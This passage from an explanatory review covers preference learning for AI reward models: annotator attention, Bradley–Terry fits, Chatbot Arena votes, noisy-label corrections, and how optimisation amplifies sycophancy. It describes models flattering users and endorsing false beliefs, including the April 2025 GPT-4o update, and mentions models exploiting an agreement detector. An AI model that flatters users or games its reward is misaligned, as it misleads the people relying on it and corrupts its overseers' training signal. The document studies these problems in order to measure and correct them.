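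Hidden differences also undermine the common rule of requesting labels where judges are evenly split. In the standard model, those labels provide the most information about the true difference. Xing shows that with limited attention this information (Fisher information) is at most β²/4 per label. A system that follows the rule could therefore use many of its labels on differences that its judges can't see.

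### A test for single scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a single score, which strongly constrains the preferences it can fit. If people pick A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the odds are 1.5 and 2.33. Under the model, the odds of A over C must be 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, or 78%. If people pick A over C only 65% of the time, no set of scores can fit all three results exactly.

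Xing states this as a test on cycles. For any loop of compared options, such as A to B to C and back to A, we add up the log-odds at each step, flipping the sign of any comparison taken in reverse. Single scores fit the data exactly if and only if the total is zero for every loop. If each log-odds is a difference between two scores, the differences cancel around a loop, just as climbs and descents cancel on a walk that ends where it began. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, we can give one option a score of 0 and find each other option's score by adding up the log-odds along any path to it, because all paths give the same total.

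If judges pay the same attention β to every pair and have no defaults, the log-odds of their choices are β times the differences in true value. These log-odds sum to zero around any loop, so they pass the test. The fitted scores are β times the true values, so the ranking is unchanged.

The rectangle comparisons fail the test because their loop total is 1.73 + 0 − 0.71 = 1.02 rather than 0. The inmates chose the two equal rectangles equally often when comparing them with each other, so any scoring has to give both the same score. The larger rectangle should then have beaten both equally often, but it did not. Comparisons can fail the test without a circular preference. The inmates never preferred one rectangle to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first.

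Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the scores are right, either. If all judges give longer answers the same bonus, the bonus becomes part of each answer's score, and all the loops still sum to zero. The test also can't be applied if each prompt has only two answers, because two answers can't form a loop.

### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Developers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model without running the test, and training produces scores whether or not the data pass. Xing shows how badly this can fail using three options with true values A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0, and no defaults. For example, B and C could be nearly identical answers, except that C contains an obvious mistake, while A is the best answer but has a completely different structure. Judges would then find B and C easy to compare, and A hard to compare with either. In the table, ε is a small positive number.

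| Comparison | True difference | Attention β | Observed log-odds | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2/3 ε |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8/3 ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10/3 ε |

Every majority is correct, since all the observed log-odds are positive. But the loop from A to B to C and back adds up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no scores fit exactly. For small log-odds, Bradley–Terry training amounts to least squares. Setting C's score to 0 and asking about each pair equally often, it picks the scores *a* and *b* that minimise

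(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε, so a = 8/3 ε and b = 10/3 ε, and B ranks first. The fit divides the loop total of 5ε equally among the three pairs, so each fitted difference is off by 5/3 ε. This error is larger than A's observed lead over B, so the lead changes sign. In effect, B scores higher because its advantage over a weak opponent was easy to see, while few judges noticed A's advantage over the same opponent.

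The reversal also occurs at larger values of ε. At ε = 0.4, judges pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. An exact Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of about 0.98 and B about 1.11, so the model predicts that B would beat A 53% of the time, even though A won 60% of those comparisons in the training data. With more labels in the same proportions, the fitted scores would converge to these same wrong values.

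If judges compare A with B more than twice as often as each other pair, the least-squares fit ranks A first again. The learned ranking therefore depends partly on how often the developer shows each pair, even with unlimited data.

The reversal can occur even when attention depends on similarity in a fairly orderly way, though the example may look contrived because it lets attention vary freely from pair to pair. He and Natenzon study a model in which choices depend on the difference in utility divided by a distance between the options. The distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. They prove that a set of choices fits this model exactly when it is moderately transitive. This means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C more often than the weaker of those two wins, unless all three rates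 are equal. Xing's example just fails this condition, since A beats C only as often as it beats B. But if we raise the log-odds of A over C from ε to 5/3 ε, the true values 2, 1 and 0 fit the model, and least squares still puts B first, with a score of 32/9 ε to A's 28/9 ε.

### What more labels cannot settle

In the three-option example, a learner that followed the majorities would have found the right order, because the example has no defaults. Once defaults are possible, the labels are compatible with almost any set of values. The table shows four explanations for a 55% majority for *a* over *b*.

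| True difference | Attention β | Default η | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| anything | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the third row, *b* is better and judges favour *a* because of a bias. With a million more labels, we could tell log-odds of 0.200 from 0.21, but every row would still fit. Comparing more options doesn't help, since each new pair adds one observed number and two unknown ones. Xing proves more generally that for any values and any attention multipliers, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. The true values therefore can't be identified from passive data, meaning labels collected without any other measurement of how the judges chose. A larger reward model or a Bayesian prior can select one explanation, but the labels can never correct that choice if it is wrong.

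If we rule out defaults, low attention can shrink a majority but can't reverse it, so every clear majority favors the better option. The sizes of the differences remain unknown. For example, values of 2, 1 and 0 fit the three-option data no better than 100, 1 and 0.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar limit for a model in which people who like one option also tend to like certain others. Infinitely many such patterns fit the same pairwise choices, but asking people to pick the best of three options would distinguish them. A later section covers this and other ways of getting more information.

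Even where labels do identify the better option, they may be very expensive. Suppose there are no defaults, β is known, and the learner has to decide whether *a* is better than *b* by δ or worse by δ. Xing proves that any method with an error probability of at most α needs at least

4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

labels. Leaving out the constant, the cost is of order 1/(β²δ²). For δ = 1, that is about 100 labels at β = 0.1 and 10,000 at β = 0.01. With a 5% error rate, the constant raises these minimums to 324 and 32,400, and a simple majority vote at β = 0.1 needs about 1,080. As β approaches zero the cost has no upper limit, so nobody can promise a sufficient number of labels without knowing that judges pay at least some minimum amount of attention.

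By these figures, it is better to have annotators judge more carefully than to collect more labels. If giving annotators more time or better tools costs ten times as much per label and raises β from 0.01 to 0.1, the number of labels needed falls by a factor of 100 and the total cost by a factor of ten. Xing proves a related limit for choosing among many possible reward functions. It holds even if the learner picks each question based on earlier answers, so better questions can't make up for the judges' inattention.

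### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for failures of the cycle test in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models. Visitors ask two anonymous models any question and vote for the better one, and the site doesn't count votes if a model's identity is revealed during the conversation (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site fits one Bradley–Terry score per model.

The data were 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models, which form 43 independent loops. Xing then split the observed log-odds into a part that one score per model can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds, weighted by the number of votes.

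Random variation alone would produce some remainder, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and exceeded 3.5% in one of every 20. The observed excess is therefore unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). It remained significant when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair, but not when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

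The excess is small. After allowing for noise, single scores lose an estimated 0.0013 bits per vote, compared with 1 bit for an even coin toss. For most purposes, one score per model describes these votes well. This doesn't show that the scores measure quality, since a shared preference for long answers would also fit single scores perfectly. Dropping ties may also have removed many of the cases that matter most to the theory, because a voter who misses the difference between two answers has good reason to call a tie.

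As Xing acknowledges, we can't tell from the votes whether inattention caused the excess. Disagreement between voters has the same effect. Suppose 60% of voters rank three models A, B, C and the other 40% rank them C, B, A, and all of them pay full attention and make no mistakes. A then beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 60% of the time. If each model had a single score, the first two results would imply that A beats C 69% of the time, so the data fail the test. Mixing prompts can also have this effect, if one model is better at poetry and another at code. Xing's theory concerns several answers to the same prompt, whereas the Arena data compare models across thousands of prompts.

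The breakdown by topic is inconclusive. The cyclic share was highest for coding prompts, at 8.1% against 4.5% expected from noise, but this excess was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). Xing suggests that code takes more attention to judge, but errors in mathematics are also easy to miss, and mathematical prompts showed no excess.

In a much larger set of 1.8 million Arena votes, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that the stronger of two related models tended to win more often than their results against other models implied. They grouped pairs of models by how closely related they were and estimated a multiplier on the log-odds for each group, relative to unrelated pairs. The multiplier was 1.37 for versions of the same model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes in the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same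 laboratory. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. The effect was in the same direction in a newer, smaller set of votes.

Bakshi and colleagues see this as a problem for Xing's explanation because they think limited attention predicts weaker majorities for pairs that are hard to tell apart, yet the majorities between near-copies are stronger. Their objection assumes that similar answers are hard to compare, but the rectangle results suggest the opposite, since people spotted the same difference in area more easily when the shapes were alike. Voters also called more ties between versions of the same model (44%, compared with 35% for unrelated models), which would make sense whether they overlooked the few differences or noticed them and had little else to weigh. Xing's equation allows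 high attention for either similar or dissimilar pairs, so it survives this objection, but the same flexibility makes it hard to refute with votes alone.

The effect barely changes the leaderboard. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for it, no two sibling models swapped places, partly because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. It may matter more for reward models, whose training pairs often consist of two answers from the same language model. In one dataset of human judgements on summaries, such pairs had a multiplier of 1.17. The effect did not appear in the training portion alone, so Bakshi and colleagues treat this as an open question. They also can't separate the effect of similarity from disagreement among voters.

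### Values and errors from behaviour alone

The difficulty of separating values from errors also arises outside comparisons. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a learner that tries to infer what a person wants from the person's actions alone. They describe the person as a reward function, which represents the person's values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and contains all the person's biases. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they assume that it already knows what the person would do in every situation.

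Even so, any reward function fits the observed behaviour, because some planner would turn it into that behaviour. They illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want Bob to win so that he will like her, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These opposite motives lead to the same call. In real life we would watch Alice in other situations, but we would interpret those with our own assumptions about how people think.

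Scientists usually choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Three absurd explanations are about as short as any can be:

- The person has no values and simply follows a fixed list of actions.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
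- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option by their own standards.

Each absurd explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself, which every explanation has to contain. A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, for instance that paying more for chocolate after thinking of a high number is a bias, but paying more for better chocolate is not. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that simplicity would favour the absurd explanations.

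This last step, which they present as a conjecture, is the weakest. They show that a sensible account of human values and biases would be complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the sensible account might still be the shortest way to generate it. By similar reasoning, simplicity couldn't lead physicists to the right laws of nature, since a bare list of everything that happens also fits the facts. The argument about reversed values is more secure. One can reverse all the values in any explanation and replace the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever it is given. The behaviour stays the same and the program becomes only slightly longer, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer the original.

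Xing's equation allows close versions of two of the absurd explanations. One sets β to zero for every pair, so all choices are habit. The other sets every default to zero and every β to 1, so all choices are a perfect record of value, if the data pass the cycle test. The equation doesn't allow a negative β, which rules out a judge who deliberately picks the worse answer, but large enough defaults can still reverse every value.

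### How good a model of human error has to be

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly infer what others want and mostly agree about it, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone. In practice, we need to know how accurate such assumptions have to be. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely correct. If small errors in the model ruined the inferred values, learning from people would be unsafe however much data we had.

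Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small errors in the assumed model of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred values, but their proof relies on an artificial case. For any set of observed actions, they construct a person who behaves almost as the model assumes but whose values are very different from the ones a learner would infer. They do this by altering the probabilities of exactly the actions in the data, and real biases are unlikely to match those actions so precisely.

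They then add a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the value of an option never makes a person turn away from it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most a constant times the KL divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts from the person's true values, so a more accurate model of human error gives a tighter bound. Their experiments with simulated biases and with people playing a lunar landing game agreed with this, although they also found a simple navigation task that breaks the condition.

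Hong and colleagues assume from the start that a learner with the correct model of the person could identify the values, so their result doesn't refute Xing or Armstrong and Mindermann. Their guarantee also offers little protection against hidden differences. If the learner assumes β = 1 and the judges' actual β is 0.5, the divergence for a true difference of 1 is only about 0.03. For the medical answers, with a true difference of 4 and an actual β of 0.05, the same learner expects 98% of judges to choose the safer answer but only 55% do, and the divergence is about 1.13. The model of the judges is therefore most wrong, and the guarantee weakest, on the pairs where a mistake could do the most harm.

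Knowing the kind of error may matter more than knowing its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this in simulations, including one of driving. The learner's inferences were very poor when it modeled a biased person as merely noisy. They were often much better when it modeled the right type of bias, such as a tendency to ignore distant consequences, even if it had the strength of the bias wrong.

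Xing's three options give a similar result. A learner that assumes only that attention varies and that there are no defaults can rank A, B and C correctly by following the majorities, without estimating any β. The same assumptions would mislead it if judges shared a liking for long answers, because it would treat a majority for the longer answer as proof that that answer was better.

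## How optimisation enlarges a bias that annotators share

If all annotators share a bias, their choices can look consistent, and a reward model will fit them well. The damage then depends on how hard the developer optimises for the reward model's scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this for one bias, a preference for answers that agree with the user.

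Sycophancy here means endorsing a false belief that the user states or implies. For example, someone who asks why so-called experts lie about climate change implies a belief without stating it. A model's sycophancy is its average probability of agreeing with the user's false belief over a set of such prompts. Agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count, and neither does a mistake that the model would have made without the user's hint.

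### How a 60% preference becomes a 98% habit

Suppose a user thinks that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. The starting model agrees in half of its answers and corrects the user in the other half, and annotators prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons between the two. A Bradley–Terry reward model then scores agreeing answers higher by ln(60/40) = 0.405.

Training under a KL penalty weights each answer by e^(λr), so it multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.405λ), or 1.5^λ. At λ = 1, the trained model agrees 60% of the time, as often as annotators preferred agreement. The factor is 7.6 at λ = 5 and 58 at λ = 10.

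| Agreement before training | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

At λ = 10, the 40% of choices that favoured the correction have almost no effect on the result. Random errors do much less harm because they can't reverse a preference for the correction, so optimisation still makes corrections more common.

Shapira and colleagues argue that a model is practically immune if it has confident knowledge and almost never agrees with a false claim before optimisation. The bottom row of the table shows that this is true only when optimisation is fairly weak.

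### The covariance theorem

Real answers don't come in two kinds with one score each. For the general case, let g be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the rate of the behaviour by

Cov(g, e^(λr)) / E[e^(λr)]

where both the covariance and the average E run over the starting model's answers to the prompt. The proof is short. After training, the rate is E[g × e^(λr)] / E[e^(λr)], and subtracting the old rate E[g] leaves the formula. In the muscle example at λ = 1, the weight e^(λr) is 1.5 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections. The covariance is 0.125 and the average weight is 1.25, so agreement rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%.

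The covariance is positive when answers with the behaviour carry more weight on average than those without it. A behaviour therefore becomes more common if it is over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers. This applies to any feature of an answer, such as its length or use of bullet points.

When optimisation is weak, agreement changes by roughly λ × Cov(g, r), so it grows if agreeing answers score higher on average. When optimisation is strong, the best answers matter most. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% are excellent and score 3. If agreement starts at 50%, it rises to 70% at λ = 1, then falls to 60% at λ = 2 and 20% at λ = 3, because by then training has made the rare excellent corrections common.

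A similar theorem covers Best-of-N selection, where only the ranking of the answers matters. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly higher than every correction, Best-of-N picks an agreeing answer whenever the N samples include one. If each sample has a 50% chance of agreeing, that happens 94% of the time at N = 4.

### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

Whether the reward favours agreement depends on mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins and average them over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices, each log-odds is the difference between the two answers' scores, so the average equals the mean score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers. Weak optimisation then increases sycophancy exactly when this average is positive.

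If the model fits imperfectly, as it does when attention is uneven, the gap can have the wrong sign. But a large enough average tilt still guarantees a positive gap. For instance, when all the choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a 60:40 tilt is enough as long as the fitted probabilities are off by less than 3.6 percentage points on average.

The reward can be higher for corrections even when agreement wins most mixed pairs, because log-odds have no lower limit and a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are tactful and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are grovelling and win only 1% of the time. Agreement then has the majority in nine out of ten pairs and gets 54% of all votes, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.09, so the reward is slightly higher for corrections.

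The average log-odds are a poor guide to what strong optimisation will do, because training can drop the grovelling answers and keep the tactful ones. In this example, agreement falls only if λ is below about 0.1, and at λ = 1 it has already risen from 50% to 57%.

### Do annotators favour agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF with 23 features, then predicted people's choices from these features. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

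Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to measure how strongly answers in three datasets agreed with users' claims. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. Excluding ties, the split is 59:41, close to that in the muscle example. The split is also 59:41 for votes from Chatbot Arena, and 52:48 for Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries.

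These figures include true claims, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that annotators teach models to flatter. That seems right as a description of annotators, but a weak preference can still have a large effect after optimisation. A score gap matching the 52:48 split would raise agreement from 50% to 69% at λ = 10.

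Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so the large lead there fits the conjecture. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so a proper test would need the prompt's author and someone else to judge the same answers.

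### Measuring the gap and optimising against it

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from a test set by Sharma and colleagues. The test set draws on TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and AQuA (algebra problems). They introduced the user's bias in two ways. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer and adds "but I'm really not sure". In others, the model has already answered and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

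For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers by giving a model opposite instructions. They then scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons: DeBERTa-v3, OpenLLaMA-3B and Beaver-7B, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often after "Are you sure?". Results were similar across the three reward models.

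The reward models therefore favoured the correction on most prompts. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that even the 30 to 40% may be partly due to style, because answers written to support the user may sound warmer or more confident. Their prompt templates also include one in which the user suggests the correct answer, and one of their example questions is "What is your favorite color?" Agreement isn't sycophantic in either case, so if the count included such prompts, the figure doesn't measure only a preference for false beliefs.

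They next applied Best-of-N selection to answers from a different model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The theorem makes this likely, since the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. But the result shows that a gap measured on answers one model was told to write carries over to another model's ordinary answers.

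The Llama model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. This is weaker evidence because it comes from a single pair of models, Shapira and colleagues don't say which reward model the training used, and the three reward models they tested favoured corrections on most prompts.

Earlier results were mixed in a way that fits the theory. Sharma and colleagues found that Best-of-N selection with the reward model behind Claude 2 made feedback on users' arguments more sycophantic, but made the model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so biased comparisons can't be its only source.

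The clearest training experiment used AI judges, whose bias the researchers could set. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote two marking schemes for each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, with one scheme rewarding the value and the other its opposite. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each scheme and counted how often it wrongly agreed with users. The difference between the paired schemes averaged 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. By the end, all 20 pairs differed in the same direction. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore supports the claim that optimisation enlarges a judge's bias, but doesn't show how common such biases are.

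### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty for a prompt is

(1/λ) × ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. Here m₁ is the average of e^(λr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the muscle example m₁/m₀ is 1.5^λ, so the penalty is 0.405 for every λ. It cancels the lead exactly, and the trained model agrees half the time, as it did at the start. With more varied scores the right penalty depends on λ, so a developer who decides to train harder has to calculate it again.

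The penalty guarantees that the best policy under the corrected reward is no more sycophantic than the starting model. Among all policies with this property, this best policy is the closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would give. Training still favours better-written corrections over worse ones, because the penalty changes only the balance between agreeing and correcting.

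The penalty doesn't reduce sycophancy that existed before training, so a model that agreed with half of users' false beliefs will still agree with half of them. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt is also impractical. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs, but this guarantees only that sycophancy doesn't rise on average.

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to detect sycophancy inside an open reward model, and subtracted the probe's output from the reward. A language model then wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the reward model picked the best. As the number of comments to choose from grew, the chosen feedback depended more on whether the user claimed to like the poem under the original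 reward, and less under the corrected one. The test covered flattery about poems, not agreement with factual errors, and Papadatos and Freedman left possible side effects to later work.

### When the user is right

In theory the penalty has no effect when the user is right, because it applies only to agreement with false beliefs. In practice someone has to decide which beliefs are false, and a developer who could do that reliably might as well reward correct answers directly. If the developer wrongly flags a true belief and applies the penalty of 0.405, and the reward otherwise favours neither agreement nor disagreement, agreement with the user falls from 50% to 12% at λ = 5. The agreement detector can also make errors, such as mistaking a neutral answer for a soft endorsement, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit them.

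No one has measured this side effect for the penalty itself, but other methods against sycophancy have had similar ones. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, altered the internal activity of Llama-3-8B to make it disagree more. Agreement with users' opinions on topics such as cats versus dogs collapsed, as intended, but agreement with plain facts, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 20%. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, used a similar method on another small model, Qwen3-4B, which had to answer without reasoning first. When challenged, the share of correct answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

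Frontier models have this problem too. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told four of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, not to defer to users. The models then deferred less to users, but also less to experts, textbooks and tool results, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87). Half of the suggestions in this test were correct. The researchers think sycophancy is partly an excess of the useful readiness to revise an answer in light of new information.

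Some methods are better than others at training a model to resist false suggestions while still accepting correct ones. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had got wrong and had the user tentatively suggest the right answer. Models trained with a method that targets their reasoning accepted 65 to 80% of these suggestions, depending on the model, and still resisted false ones well. The agreement penalty needs a similar test, because a model that agrees with fewer false claims may simply be agreeing less with all claims, including true ones.

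### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

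The covariance theorem shows how a moderate change in the weights could reverse the direction of training, even if neither signal changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores corrections higher by 0.3 and the thumbs signal scores agreement higher by 0.6. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and 20% on the thumbs signal, corrections lead by 0.12, and at λ = 10 agreement falls from 50% to 23%. With equal weights, agreement leads by 0.15 and rises from 50% to 82%.

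OpenAI's checks before the release had a related weakness. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update on the strength of the users' reactions. If users' ratings favour agreeable answers, relying on users' reactions in a trial will tend to favour the same bias that the ratings introduced.

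The incident is good evidence that a reward based partly on users' approval can make a deployed model more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence for the details of the theory. Thumbs ratings judge one answer at a time instead of comparing answers, and most of the behaviour OpenAI described was flattery and emotional validation, with no mention of false factual beliefs. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI doesn't report training the same model with and without the ratings, which would have been necessary to isolate their effect.

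## Correcting for error inside the reward model

A developer who knows what kinds of errors judges make can build that knowledge into the training loss. This works well when errors are random and the developer knows how common they are. Biases that judges share are harder to correct, because someone has to identify which choices they affected. The most recent methods use another AI system to do this.

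### Undoing a known rate of flips

If random errors reverse a fraction *s* of the recorded choices, as in Wu's label-swapping experiment, a true preference of *p* appears as

(1 − 2s)p + s

At *s* = 0.2, for example, a *p* of 90% appears as 74%. Anyone who knows *s* can recover *p*, since (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9.

Raising the optimisation strength λ is only a rough substitute, because flips shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. At s = 0.2, the fitted gap for a 60% preference falls from 0.41 to 0.24, while the gap for a 99% preference falls from 4.6 to 1.35. Flips can also make data fail Xing's cycle test even when every judge is equally attentive. With true utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and the same flip rate, the recorded log-odds add up to 0.15 around the cycle instead of zero.

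Most work on this correction concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty in reverse, working back from a policy to the rewards that would make it optimal. The implied score gap between answers *a* and *b* is

(1/λ) × [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))]

where π is the policy and π₀ the starting policy. DPO puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry loss, so a correction to the loss works for DPO and for reward models alike.

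Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed such a correction. They take the ordinary loss for the recorded label, weight it by 1 − s, subtract *s* times the loss for the opposite label, and divide by 1 − 2s. To see why this works, let L be the ordinary loss for the true label and L′ the loss for its reverse. At s = 0.2, 80% of labels are correct and cost (0.8L − 0.2L′)/0.6, and the other 20% cost (0.8L′ − 0.2L)/0.6. The average is

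[0.8 × (0.8L − 0.2L′) + 0.2 × (0.8L′ − 0.2L)] / 0.6 = L

The L′ terms cancel, so on average the noisy labels give the same loss as clean ones. An older remedy, label smoothing, adds the second term instead of subtracting it. This discourages overconfidence but moves the estimate the wrong way, from 74% to 64% in the example.

The correction makes training less precise. In Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, flipping a fraction s of the labels multiplies the estimation error by 1/(1 − 2s), which is 1.7 at 20% flips and 5 at 40%. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, offsetting this increase takes about 2.8 times as many labels at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%.

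Their theory also assumes that the developer knows *s*, which nobody can observe directly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, cite estimates of 20 to 40% for real datasets and treat the rate as a setting to tune. They put the flips into the choice model, so that the loss for a label whose chosen answer leads by Δ is, apart from a constant,

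−log[(1 − s)σ(Δ) + sσ(−Δ)]

The ordinary loss is steepest for the labels that contradict the model most, and many of those labels are mistakes. If the model scores the chosen answer 5 points below the rejected one, the slope of the ordinary loss is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. The slope of the corrected loss with s = 0.2 is only 0.02.

They also prove that training still reaches the right solution if the developer sets *s* too high, but the proof assumes that without errors everyone would prefer the same answer in each pair. Suppose the true preference for one answer is 90%, the true flip rate is 20%, and the developer sets *s* to 0.4. That answer wins 74% of the recorded comparisons, but the model can predict at most 60% for any answer, so training pushes the score gap towards infinity. The model still ranks the right answer first, but the gap no longer shows how strong the preference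 is.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) guards against unfavourable mixtures of training pairs, so it does not need to estimate a flip rate. However, its method adds a parameter that may need tuning for each application.

### When errors depend on the pair

Correcting with a single flip rate multiplies every recorded share's distance from 50% by the same factor. Suppose the true preference is always 90%, but half the pairs are easy and never flipped, while the other half are hard and flipped 40% of the time. The recorded shares are then 90% and 58%. Correcting both with the average flip rate of 20% gives 117%, which is impossible, and 63%, which is much too low. And if most judges are misled in the same way, the wrong answer has the majority both before and after the correction.

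Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate each pair's flip probability from features such as answer length. They reversed labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, using a rule based on such features, then trained a small language model, Pythia-1B, on the altered data. The table gives accuracy on clean test pairs.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
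|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Robust DPO, one rate | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| A flip probability for each pair | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

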